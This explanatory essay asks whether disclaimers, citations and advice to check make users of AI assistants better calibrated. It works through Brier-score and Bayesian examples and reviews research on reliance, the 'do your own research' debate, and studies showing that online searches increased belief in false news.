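# Does encouraging independent verification make users of AI assistants better calibrated?

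## What does it mean for a user of an assistant to be well calibrated?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. The companies that run them commonly advise users to check answers, assuming that checking brings a person's confidence into line with the assistant's accuracy. The evidence on whether it does comes from research on forecasting, false news, web search and human–computer interaction, which measure good judgement in different ways.

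Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood pressure tablet, and the assistant replies in two fluent paragraphs that it is. A general warning appears below the answer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses warnings of this kind. The same warning appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help the user tell whether this one is right. The user can ignore the warning, feel a little less sure, look the matter up or disregard the answer, and in each case ends up with some degree of confidence that the two drugs are safe together.

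### Confidence in a claim and trust in the assistant

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among those they assign a given probability equals that probability. For example, a well-calibrated user who is 80% sure of each of many answers gets about 80% of them right. The user is overconfident if only 70% are right and underconfident if 95% are. Nobody can be well or badly calibrated about a single answer, so a user who was 80% sure about the painkiller and was wrong could still be well calibrated.

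Their review found overconfidence in most tasks. Weather forecasters were a striking exception, perhaps because they state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. A user may ask an assistant as many questions as a forecaster makes forecasts, but often has no comparable way to learn whether the answers were right.

Confidence in a claim differs from trust, which is an attitude towards the assistant as a whole. A person can think highly of an assistant and still be only 60% confident in its answer about drug interactions. Trust also differs from what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may distrust a system but have to depend on it anyway, or trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models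 with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' trust ratings correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the system's advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Confidence in a particular judgement also differs from general confidence in oneself. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) showed 503 people ten true and ten false headlines and asked how sure they were of each verdict. People were better at telling true from false on the headlines they felt surer about. The researchers also measured general confidence by asking people how well they had done at identifying blurred images. People with high general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although this result did not hold up in a replication with 498 people. The researchers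 warn that an intervention aimed at overconfidence could also lower people's confidence in particular judgements, where confidence carries useful information.

### Discernment and general scepticism

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Researchers usually measure it as belief in true items minus belief in false items. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news. They separately measured the direction in which people err and found a small lean towards doubt, meaning that people were somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. That result concerns headlines and may not carry over to an assistant's answers.

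General scepticism is a lower readiness to believe any claim, true or false, with no gain in discernment. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, came close to observing it. They exposed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant, and those in the United States had disappeared a week later. When belief in both kinds of claim falls, whether discernment improves or worsens depends on which fell further, so a study that tests only false claims cannot detect general scepticism. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement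 of the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that the scepticism in such experiments is partly an artefact of study design.

### What a warning does to the Brier score

One number reflects both calibration and discernment. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. In the form now usual, one takes the confidence p in each answer (from 0 to 1), sets y at 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences over n answers:

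B = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain".) Saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that this means people minimise their expected score by stating what they really believe. A user who thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right would expect a worse score from stating any other figure.

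Suppose an assistant is right on 75 of 100 answers, and three people use it.

An unwarned user is 90% sure of every answer, so each right answer adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The average over the hundred answers is 0.21.

A user who has read the warning about mistakes lowers their confidence to 70% on every answer. Each right answer now adds 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for an average of 0.19.

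A discerning user is 95% sure of 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% sure of the other 40, of which 18 are right. The average squared difference between the user's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) is about 0.13.

The reason for the differences becomes visible once one splits the score into parts. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a division, due to the meteorologist Murphy, that fits this case:

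B = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty here depends only on the assistant's hit rate, so it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for all three users. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the hit rate at that confidence. Resolution increases as a user sorts the answers into groups whose hit rates differ from the overall 75%, and is zero if the user treats all answers alike.

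| User | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Mean confidence in right answers | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 0.21 | 0.0225 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Warned | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Discerning | 0.1275 | 0 | 0.06 | 83% | 51% | 32 points |

The warning removed almost nine-tenths of the miscalibration but did not improve discernment. The warned user is as sure of the 25 wrong answers as of the 75 right ones, and has no better idea than before which to look up. This is general scepticism by the definition above, but it improved calibration because the user started out too confident. A stronger warning could easily have undone the gain. If the user were 75% confident in every answer, the score would be 0.1875, the best anyone can reach without telling right answers from wrong ones. At 60% confidence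 it would be back to 0.21, and at 50% it would be 0.25, worse than with no warning.

Brier noticed that a rain forecaster could also earn credit for judging a period as a whole without distinguishing one day from another. In a run of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The real forecasts, which did distinguish between days, scored 0.19.

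Some studies instead report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across levels of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out that this measures only calibration, while the Brier score also penalises a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who was right 75% of the time and always reported 75% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score combines the two qualities, so a fall in it does not show which one changed. Researchers therefore do best to report them separately, as Steyvers and colleagues did in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with a "calibration gap" and a "discrimination gap".

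### From confidence to reliance

Researchers use the term reliance to describe whether a user acts on an assistant's answer, for example by taking a painkiller. Overreliance means accepting an answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that it requires both at once.

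Whether a user relies on an answer depends on how confident they are in it and how sure they need to be before acting. Suppose the three users act on anything they think is more likely true than false. The unwarned and warned users both accept all 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, so the warning has no observable effect. For a question about medicines, they might want to be at least 80% sure. The unwarned user still accepts every answer, but the warned user now accepts none, so the warned user's cases of overreliance drop from 25 to 0 and cases of underreliance rise from 0 to 75. The discerning user accepts the same 60 answers under either standard, with 3 cases of overreliance and 18 of underreliance. If an experiment used the 80% standard and counted only overreliance, the warned user would rank first.

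Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. A score that combines the two can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' appropriate-reliance score. Participants followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%), but they did not override incorrect advice more often (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without explanations). The paper cautions against reading the higher score as a sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

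People sometimes agree with an assistant because they already knew the answer, so many experiments have participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of overreliance, which covers only cases where someone abandons a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Under this definition, researchers can't infer anything about reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. The design is clean, but it doesn't fit everyday use well, since people often ask an assistant because they have no first answer. The broader definition, accepting a wrong answer for any reason, suits that situation better.

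### The chain from doubt to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, and they divide verification into attempts and successes. By scepticism they mean recognising that a particular response may be wrong or may need checking, which is narrower than general scepticism and is called "doubt" here. Advice to check can change a user's reliance only if the user doubts a response, tries to check it, and succeeds.

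Verification here means checking a claim against at least one other source. An attempt succeeds only if it confirms a right answer or catches a wrong one.

Any step in this chain can fail. Our user may doubt the answer about the painkiller but be too busy to look it up. A search may lead to a page that repeats the error, or to a correct leaflet that the user misreads. Or someone may find the right answer and still follow the assistant. People also skip steps, most simply by rejecting an answer they doubt without checking it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, one participant described the first step: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The remark doesn't show whether the check was correct.

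Common outcome measures attach to different parts of this chain.

| What researchers record | Link it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust in the assistant | None directly | Whether the user doubts this answer |
| Confidence in a particular answer, before any check | Doubt | Whether the user goes on to check |
| Clicks on sources, searches | Attempted check | Whether the verdict was right |
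| The user's verdict after checking, compared with the truth | Successful check | Whether the user acted on it |
| Rate of agreeing with the assistant, or of switching to its answer | Reliance | Whether the reliance was appropriate |
| Overreliance and underreliance, counted separately | Reliance, sorted by whether the answer was right | Whether a check or mere doubt produced it |
| Accuracy of the final decision | The end result | Which link held or failed |

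Most of the evidence is at the bottom of that table. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So if reliance falls after a warning, the usual experiment cannot show whether people looked things up or simply believed less.

### Nudges and boosts

Encouragement to verify takes several forms. Disclaimers, citations and reminders are verification cues, meaning things in an answer or interface that suggest checking. A disclaimer is a standing warning that errors are possible. A citation attaches a source to a claim, which makes the claim easier to check. A reminder appears at a particular moment, such as before the user acts on medical advice. A compulsory check stops the user from continuing until they complete a step, such as opening a source. Training teaches people how to check, usually ahead of time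 and away from the assistant.

Behavioural scientists would sort most of these into nudges and boosts. A nudge steers behaviour by changing the setting, while a boost teaches a skill that people can use on their own. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) counts warnings, reminders and disclosures as "educative" nudges, because they inform people a little but leave their abilities much as they were. One of its examples of a boost is training in lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out who is behind it and what other sources say about it. Compulsory checks fit neither category neatly. They teach nothing, so they aren't boosts, and although they change the setting, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's original definition requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid.

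Herzog and Hertwig, who favour boosting, expect behaviour to revert after an ordinary nudge ends, but expect the effects of a successful long-term boost to persist. However, a boost requires people who are able and willing to learn, while a disclaimer only has to be displayed. A disclaimer or reminder acts mainly on two steps in the chain, doubt and the decision to check. It doesn't help users search well, which is the step training targets.

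## When should checking a claim bring belief closer to the truth?

A check can improve a user's confidence only if what the user finds depends on whether the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which confidence should move. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, because the claim is true in three cases for every one in which it is false. In odds form the rule is:

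odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise the user's confidence in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the user's confidence should not change, however much the evidence seems to support the claim.

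### A search that finds the claim repeated

Suppose a user reads that the city council plans to ban gas cookers, and gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. The user searches for it and finds several pages that repeat it. The user assumes such pages would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, so the user is now 77% sure the claim is true.

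But people repeat false claims too. Suppose pages like these in fact turn up 60% of the time when a claim of this kind is false. The likelihood ratio is then 80/60, or about 1.33, the new odds are 4 to 7, and the correct probability is 36%. The search did produce evidence for the claim, but the user overestimated its strength. This mistake is easy to make in a data void, where little reliable material exists for the search term and the only results may be pages that repeat the claim.

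Suppose a user checks 1,000 claims of this kind, of which 300 are true. The search finds pages repeating 240 of the true claims and 420 of the false ones. Only 36% of these 660 claims are true, but the user, still working from the wrong assumption, is 77% sure of each. The search finds nothing for the other 340 claims. About 18% of those are true, but the user gives each a 9% chance.

| User | Brier score | Mean belief in true claims | Mean belief in false claims | Discernment |
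|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not check | 0.21 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Checks, with the right likelihood ratio | 0.20 | 33% | 29% | 4 points |
| Checks, with the wrong likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 64% | 50% | 14 points |

The user who overrated the pages would have done better not to search. Their Brier score is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, and their average belief in false claims rose from 30% to 50%. Yet their discernment improved more than that of the user who found the same pages and weighed them correctly, because discernment grows when people exaggerate a real but small difference. Researchers who reported only discernment could count this search as a success.

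If a user applies the right likelihood ratio, checking can't worsen their expected Brier score, because their confidence stays calibrated and sorting claims by whether they turn up on other pages can only add resolution. Some checks still mislead, since the user's confidence in the 60 true claims for which the search found nothing drops from 30% to 18%.

### Checking an assistant that is usually right

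Most users of an assistant start from a better position than 30%. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question, the assistant is right on 95% of such questions, and the user's own way of checking gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Suppose also that the check is no more likely to fail on the questions the assistant gets wrong than on the others. Over 1,000 questions the results look like this:

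| | Check right | Check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 760 | 190 |
| Assistant wrong | 40 | 10 |

A user who always sided with the check would correct 40 wrong answers but reject 190 right ones, lowering their accuracy from 95% to 80%. Each of those 190 mistakes would feel like successful verification, because the user had doubted an answer, looked it up and found something that contradicted it.

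This check should change how confident the user is, but never which answer they choose. The check and the assistant agree on 770 questions and are both right on 760 of them, so after agreement the user should be 98.7% confident. They disagree on 230, and the assistant is right on 190 of those, so the user should still favour the assistant's answer, with 83% confidence. The Brier score improves a little, from 0.048 to 0.043.

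The larger benefit is that the user learns where to look next. The 230 disagreements contain 40 of the assistant's 50 errors. Someone who needed to be 90% sure before acting could go ahead on the other 770 questions and investigate only the 230. If a second check of the same quality, with independent errors, also disagreed with the assistant, confidence in the assistant's answer would fall to 54%. The user should switch answers only after a third contrary result, which would lower that confidence to 23%.

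A more reliable check can overturn an answer on its own. A user who looks up the painkiller in the official patient leaflet and reads it carefully might get the right answer 99% of the time. If the leaflet contradicted the assistant, the chance that the assistant was right would fall to 16%. Checking therefore raises accuracy when the check is more reliable than the assistant on that kind of question, or when several weaker checks agree.

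The figures so far assume that the assistant's errors and the check's errors are independent. Suppose instead that when the assistant is wrong, the check leads to the same wrong answer 70% of the time, perhaps because the user's search finds the same page the assistant relied on. The assistant and the check then agree on 760 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so agreement warrants only 95.6% confidence, hardly more than the 95% the user started with. A user who believed the errors were independent would be 98.7% confident. They would expect about one in 77 of the answers that passed the check to be wrong, when the actual rate is about one in 23.

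### What makes a check worth doing

The examples yield three conditions. A check has to be diagnostic, meaning that its result depends on whether the claim is true. Its errors have to be independent of the assistant's. And the user has to give the result the right weight.

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, illustrate diagnosticity with someone who wonders whether it is raining and sees drops of water on the window. If a neighbour's sprinkler often wets the same window, the drops are poor evidence, and the person should step outside. If the sprinkler runs for only ten seconds a week, in the middle of the night, the window is good enough. The quality of the check depends on facts the person may not know. Ballantyne and colleagues call an inquiry competent only if it would lead to the right answer often enough and the inquirer isn't ignoring a known reason for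 doubt. Someone who has never heard of the sprinkler meets the second requirement but may still fail the first, and so may a user who doesn't know how often false claims fill a page of search results.

Checking more sources adds almost nothing if they all got the claim from the same place, as when five websites copy one press release. Sources can also make the same error without copying, because some questions are hard for everyone. The assistant, a health website and the user may all be wrong about an obscure drug interaction because few people have studied it. A user's overall success rate at checking may therefore overstate how well they do on the questions the assistant gets wrong.

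People often misjudge the weight of good evidence. According to research described by Ballantyne and colleagues, this is because they stop looking too soon when the first few results agree, seek out material that supports what they already believe, and judge that material less critically. A little practice can make matters worse. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning asked novices to act as doctors and diagnose patients from helpful but imperfect symptoms. The novices began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose well above their accuracy, an effect the researchers called the "beginner's bubble". If something similar happens to people who have just started checking an assistant's answers, they may come to trust their own checks too much after a few early successes.

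Users can't be expected to know these probabilities exactly, but they can do a rough version of the calculation by asking how likely they would be to find the same evidence if the claim were false. The user with the gas cookers could have asked this. A general warning that assistants make mistakes doesn't prompt anyone to ask it, because the warning is about the reliability of the assistant, not of the check.

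### How often assistants are right

The weight a check deserves also depends on the assistant's accuracy, which in late 2026 varies widely with the model and the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. At the low end, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, answered 69% correctly.

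The researchers also measured consistency by grouping the questions into sets of four close variants. A model got credit for a set only if it answered every variant correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all. The five best models averaged 85.8% by this standard. So when a user sees an assistant answer a question correctly, they have less assurance than they might think that it will get the next question of the same kind right.

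Asking the same model again is often a poor check. The most reliable model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four tries and 2.1% incorrectly on all four. Asking it again could have revealed a problem on only the remaining 0.4%. Wrong answers also usually come without a warning. Across all 18 models, only 4% of them were noncommittal.

Models and people did better on different types of question, which affects when checking should help. On the original question in each set, the models were right 98% of the time in mathematics and symbol manipulation but 83% of the time when they had to interpret an image. People, working without calculators or web search, were right 76% of the time in mathematics and 84% of the time on images. They answered a larger pool of candidate questions, so only the order of the two categories is comparable. Still, someone who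 counts the mugs in a photograph and gets a different number from the assistant has fair reason to trust their own count, while someone who disagrees with it about a logic puzzle has probably made a mistake.

These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the set is harder for models than ordinary questions of the same sort. They also gave the models no search engine or other tools, while the assistants people use for news and health questions can often search.

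The figures are lower for contested political claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in teaching people to check online sources, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". The three-quarters figure covers only false narratives, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots would wrongly reject true ones.

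Accuracy on such questions has been rising. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested AI models on election questions in 2024, and a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that a year earlier he would have advised voters to rely on an internet search instead of AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

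In the table, the user's check is always 80% accurate, its errors are independent of the assistant's, and only the assistant's accuracy varies. The figures are rough, but they show how much the value of the same check can depend on the assistant.

| Assistant's accuracy | Chance the assistant is right if the check agrees | Chance the assistant is right if the check disagrees | Better answer when they disagree |
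|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | The check's |
| 75% | 92% | 43% | The check's |
| 95% | 98.7% | 83% | The assistant's |
| 97% | 99.2% | 89% | The assistant's |

For election questions in 2024, it was sensible for users to side with their own search whenever it contradicted a chatbot. Users who still do this will be less accurate wherever the assistant has become more reliable than their search. They seldom know which is more reliable for a given question, and an assistant that is excellent at arithmetic gives little sign of being worse at reading a chart.

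### The dispute over "doing your own research"

Philosophers have debated a closely related question under the slogan "do your own research", which Ballantyne and colleagues take to mean answering a question without depending on other people's answers. Verification, as defined here, is less demanding. Someone who compares an assistant's answer with a hospital's website has checked the answer, even though they still depend on the hospital.

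*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the classic case for depending on others. People believe countless things for which they personally have no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. But they may have good reason to think that an expert has done the inquiry needed to get the evidence. Hardwig's first premise is that this gives them a good reason to share the expert's belief. If it didn't, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

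Hardwig adds that laypeople often cannot carry out the inquiry themselves, judge its merits or even follow it. Someone who struggled with calculus may never be able to assess the evidence for relativity. If so, a layperson who insists on independent judgement will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient can ask several doctors about a cardiologist before making an appointment, but that only adds more experts for the patient to rely on.

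A layperson's finding that contradicts the experts is therefore weak evidence. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagined an amateur experimenting in a chemistry laboratory. If the amateur got a result that contradicted established science, they could rightly assume they had made a mistake. The same reasoning applied to the 95% accurate assistant and the 80% accurate check, but here the gap in accuracy is wider.

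Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, uses this to argue against lay research on expert topics. Plausible but misleading material is abundant on subjects such as vaccines and the September 11 attacks, and Levy argues that telling good material from bad takes very narrow expertise. Even a cognitive neuroscientist may be unable to assess claims in developmental neuroscience. Levy concludes that lay research is an unreliable way to form beliefs. Even a layperson who reaches the truth will have met many objections that they can't answer, which weakens their justification for believing it. Levy also holds that deferring to an expert consensus typically does no worse than one's own research, and often does much better.

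The argument depends mostly on that last premise, which Levy made more cautious after a reviewer pointed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings in several sciences failed to hold up. Levy withdrew the claim that deference is reliable and kept the claim that it is more reliable than the alternative. The remaining claim is enough for the argument, but it implies that a person who defers to a field with a poor record should hold the resulting belief with modest confidence, even if they have no better way of answering the question.

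Levy also points to communities that prize independent research. Members of a large online forum for conspiracy theories spend much of their time evaluating evidence, and groups opposed to Covid-19 mask rules taught their members to analyse raw data. These observations fit the view that lay research leads people astray, but they fit equally well with the view that people who already distrust the authorities do more of their own research because they have nobody else to rely on. A general preference for seeing things for oneself doesn't seem to explain much either. *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026), an experiment published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, found only a weak link between belief in conspiracy theories and a preference for first-hand evidence in a perceptual task. Such a correlation, strong or weak, can't establish whether research changes what people believe.

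The main reply to the case for deference is that people must still choose whom to defer to. In *Playing the Expert*, Joshua Blanchard (2023) imagines two laypeople arguing about the origins of Covid-19. One has memorised the arguments of scientists who favour a natural origin, and the other has memorised the arguments of scientists who suspect a laboratory leak. Both may think they have done their own research, but each has in effect picked an expert, and telling them to trust the experts would not settle which expert to trust.

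Levy accepts that laypeople face this choice and calls the appropriate response "shallow research". It means consulting sources that experts or journalists have written for non-experts and that one has good reason to think reliable. A person unsure about David Irving's Holocaust denial, for example, could read Wikipedia and a book by the historian Richard Evans. They would look for evidence about who has the better credentials and the support of other historians, and defer to that person, without combing the German archives or trying to master the scholarly literature.

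This answers the reply only where the surrounding institutions work. Soviet scientific bodies endorsed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity, and a Soviet citizen who did some shallow research would have found them all in agreement. Levy concedes that individuals cannot certify the authorities from outside, and that advice to trust recognised institutions begs the question against anyone who doubts them. The institutions' errors are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Levy argues that even then, a layperson's own research would rarely do better. That may be true on average, but it does little to help someone work out whether their own research is an exception.

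Ballantyne and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the individual. They recommend "humble inquiry", in which people ask whether they are competent to answer a question before they try, and defer, seek training or go ahead with caution depending on the answer. But the beginner's bubble affects this judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that asking the question helps only people who are reasonably well attuned to the limits of their competence. They also warn against simply urging people to do more research, which can lead them further into error. This happened to amateur mathematicians who spent decades trying to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no general method exists. In a newspaper article, Ballantyne and Dunning advise anyone set on doing their own research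 to first research how to do it well.

Levy sees a place for deeper lay research if its aim is understanding. He compares it to a school experiment on Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. Pupils whose results don't fit the law blame their technique rather than doubt the law. Levy recommends that laypeople treat their own investigations the same way, and not become less confident in the experts' view when they find apparently good evidence against it.

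Taken literally, that claim is too strong. A contrary result from a check with any diagnostic value should lower confidence somewhat, as it did in the example above, from 95% to 83%. Levy also says that enough failures to confirm the expert view, if sufficiently varied, can begin to count against it, which would be impossible if each one counted for nothing. It is more defensible to say that each failure should count for a little, and that varied failures should count for more because they are less likely to share a cause. This agrees with the arithmetic, where three independent contrary checks were needed to overturn the assistant's answer.

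Other defenders of lay inquiry mostly cite benefits besides accuracy. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, reviews several proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson, including understanding why something is true, being able to answer objections and practicing intellectual humility. Winokur adds that less skilled people can learn how to inquire by watching a novice do it well. These may be good reasons to encourage people to investigate, but they don't show that a person's belief about the question will end up closer to the truth. Matheson grants that expert testimony is usually the better way to achieve that.

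In Hardwig's account, experts earn deference through sustained and systematic inquiry into a subject. When an assistant answers a medical question, the answer usually rests on other people's inquiry, and the user may not be able to see whose. Comparing the answer with a named authority is a way for users to find out whom they are relying on, and Levy approves of this kind of shallow research. The arguments against doing one's own research apply to more ambitious checks. The user with the painkiller question has good reason to read the official leaflet or ask a pharmacist, but much less reason to trust their own reading of the clinical trials over either.

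## Why did searching online make people more likely to believe false news?

Public bodies often advise people to check doubtful claims with a search engine. In 2021, for example, the US Surgeon General's office told people who were unsure about a health claim to type it into a search engine and see whether a credible source had verified it (*How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, Scientific American). Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In all five of their experiments, searching made people more likely to rate a false article as true.

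### How the experiments worked

Aslett and colleagues wanted to test articles while they were still spreading. Studies of false news often use stories that a fact-checking organisation has already examined, and by then the fact-check is online and most of the story's readers have already seen it. Each day the researchers took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of American news sites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear political leaning. In four of the five studies, participants read the articles within two or three days of publication, on the sites where they first appeared.

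Nobody had yet established whether such new articles were true, so the researchers paid professional fact-checkers from leading national news organisations to rate each one as "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Usually five fact-checkers rated an article, and the researchers treated the most common verdict as the truth. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree.

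Participants chose from the same three verdicts and also rated each article from 1 ("definitely not true") to 7 ("definitely true"). Before giving their verdicts, people in the search condition were asked to find evidence about the article's central claim from another source. Their instructions suggested a keyword search and asked for the best evidence available. If they found nothing they trusted, the instructions told them to look for relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That advice could have led some people to poor pages, but the researchers found similar effects in another experiment that left out some of the instructions.

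### The five studies

| Study | Dates | Comparison | Verdicts on false articles | Rise in the chance of rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov 2019 – Jan 2020 | People told to search and people not told to | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Nov 2019 – Feb 2020 | The same people before and after searching | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Mar – Apr 2020 | As in Study 2, with the same articles months later | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
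| 4 | May – June 2020 | As in Study 2, with articles about Covid-19 | 772 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | July – Nov 2021 | As in Study 1, with software recording the searches | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

In Study 1, Aslett and colleagues recruited 3,006 Americans, randomly assigned them to search online or not, and showed each of them three articles. The fact-checkers judged 13 of the articles false or misleading. Searching raised the probability of rating one of these as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. This implies that people who weren't told to search rated them true about 30% of the time. The effect on the seven-point scale was small and not statistically significant.

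In Study 2, 1,010 people rated a false article, searched for evidence, and then rated it again. The researchers considered this a harder test, since people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. Yet after searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated the article false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had first rated it true switched to "false or misleading".

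Study 3 repeated this with 982 new people, three to five months after the articles came out. That gave fact-checkers and reporters time to respond to the stories, but the effect was almost as large. Study 4 used 13 false articles about Covid-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily, and the effect was again similar.

Study 5 returned to comparing separate groups, this time of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The search group had to install a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and to search in order to receive full payment. The effect was the largest of the five studies, perhaps because more people searched.

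These designs have different weaknesses. Studies 2 to 4 compared people's verdicts before and after searching, but had no comparison group that rated an article twice without searching. Some people may have changed their verdict on reflection, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. Study 5 avoided this problem but lost 62% of the people who entered the search group, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers attributed this to the extension, which switched off unless people waited at least five seconds on each results page. The people who remained in the two groups were demographically similar, but may have differed in patience or care. Study 1 had a proper comparison group and much closer dropout rates (58% and 51% after the consent questions), so its estimate of 5.7 points is probably the most trustworthy, although it only just reached statistical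 significance (P = 0.037).

### How a search can mislead

The researchers' main explanation is the data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018. *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, describes how manipulators exploit search terms that return few results.

The process might go as follows. A low-quality site publishes a false story containing an unusual phrase, and similar sites copy both the story and the phrase. Mainstream outlets ignore the story or cover the subject in different words. Fact-checkers may take weeks to respond, and they never get to most false stories. Meanwhile, a reader who doubts the story searches for the phrase and finds the pages that use it. The reader sees several sites reporting the same thing and concludes that the story is probably true, without realising that the sites copied one another. The user with the gas cookers made the same mistake.

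One of the articles in Study 5 warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use that phrase. When participants searched for "engineered famine", 63% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with none of their searches for "famine" without "engineered". The researchers counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites.

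The other searches in Study 5 followed the same pattern. Among people checking false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of people checking true articles. About 9% of searches for false articles consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. This is partly because searching for a headline tends to bring up the article itself, but the gap remained large (57% and 18%) when the researchers excluded it.

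These figures also show that pasting headlines can't explain most of the exposure. Few searches were pasted, so they made up only about a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. But people can also borrow part of a headline's wording. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches about false articles from Study 5. Participants who ended up believing an article used more of its headline's words and kept using them when they searched again. Those who correctly rejected the article used fewer from the start and moved further from the headline with each search. They also searched slightly more often (1.8 times on average, compared with 1.5), and later searches tended to return better sources.

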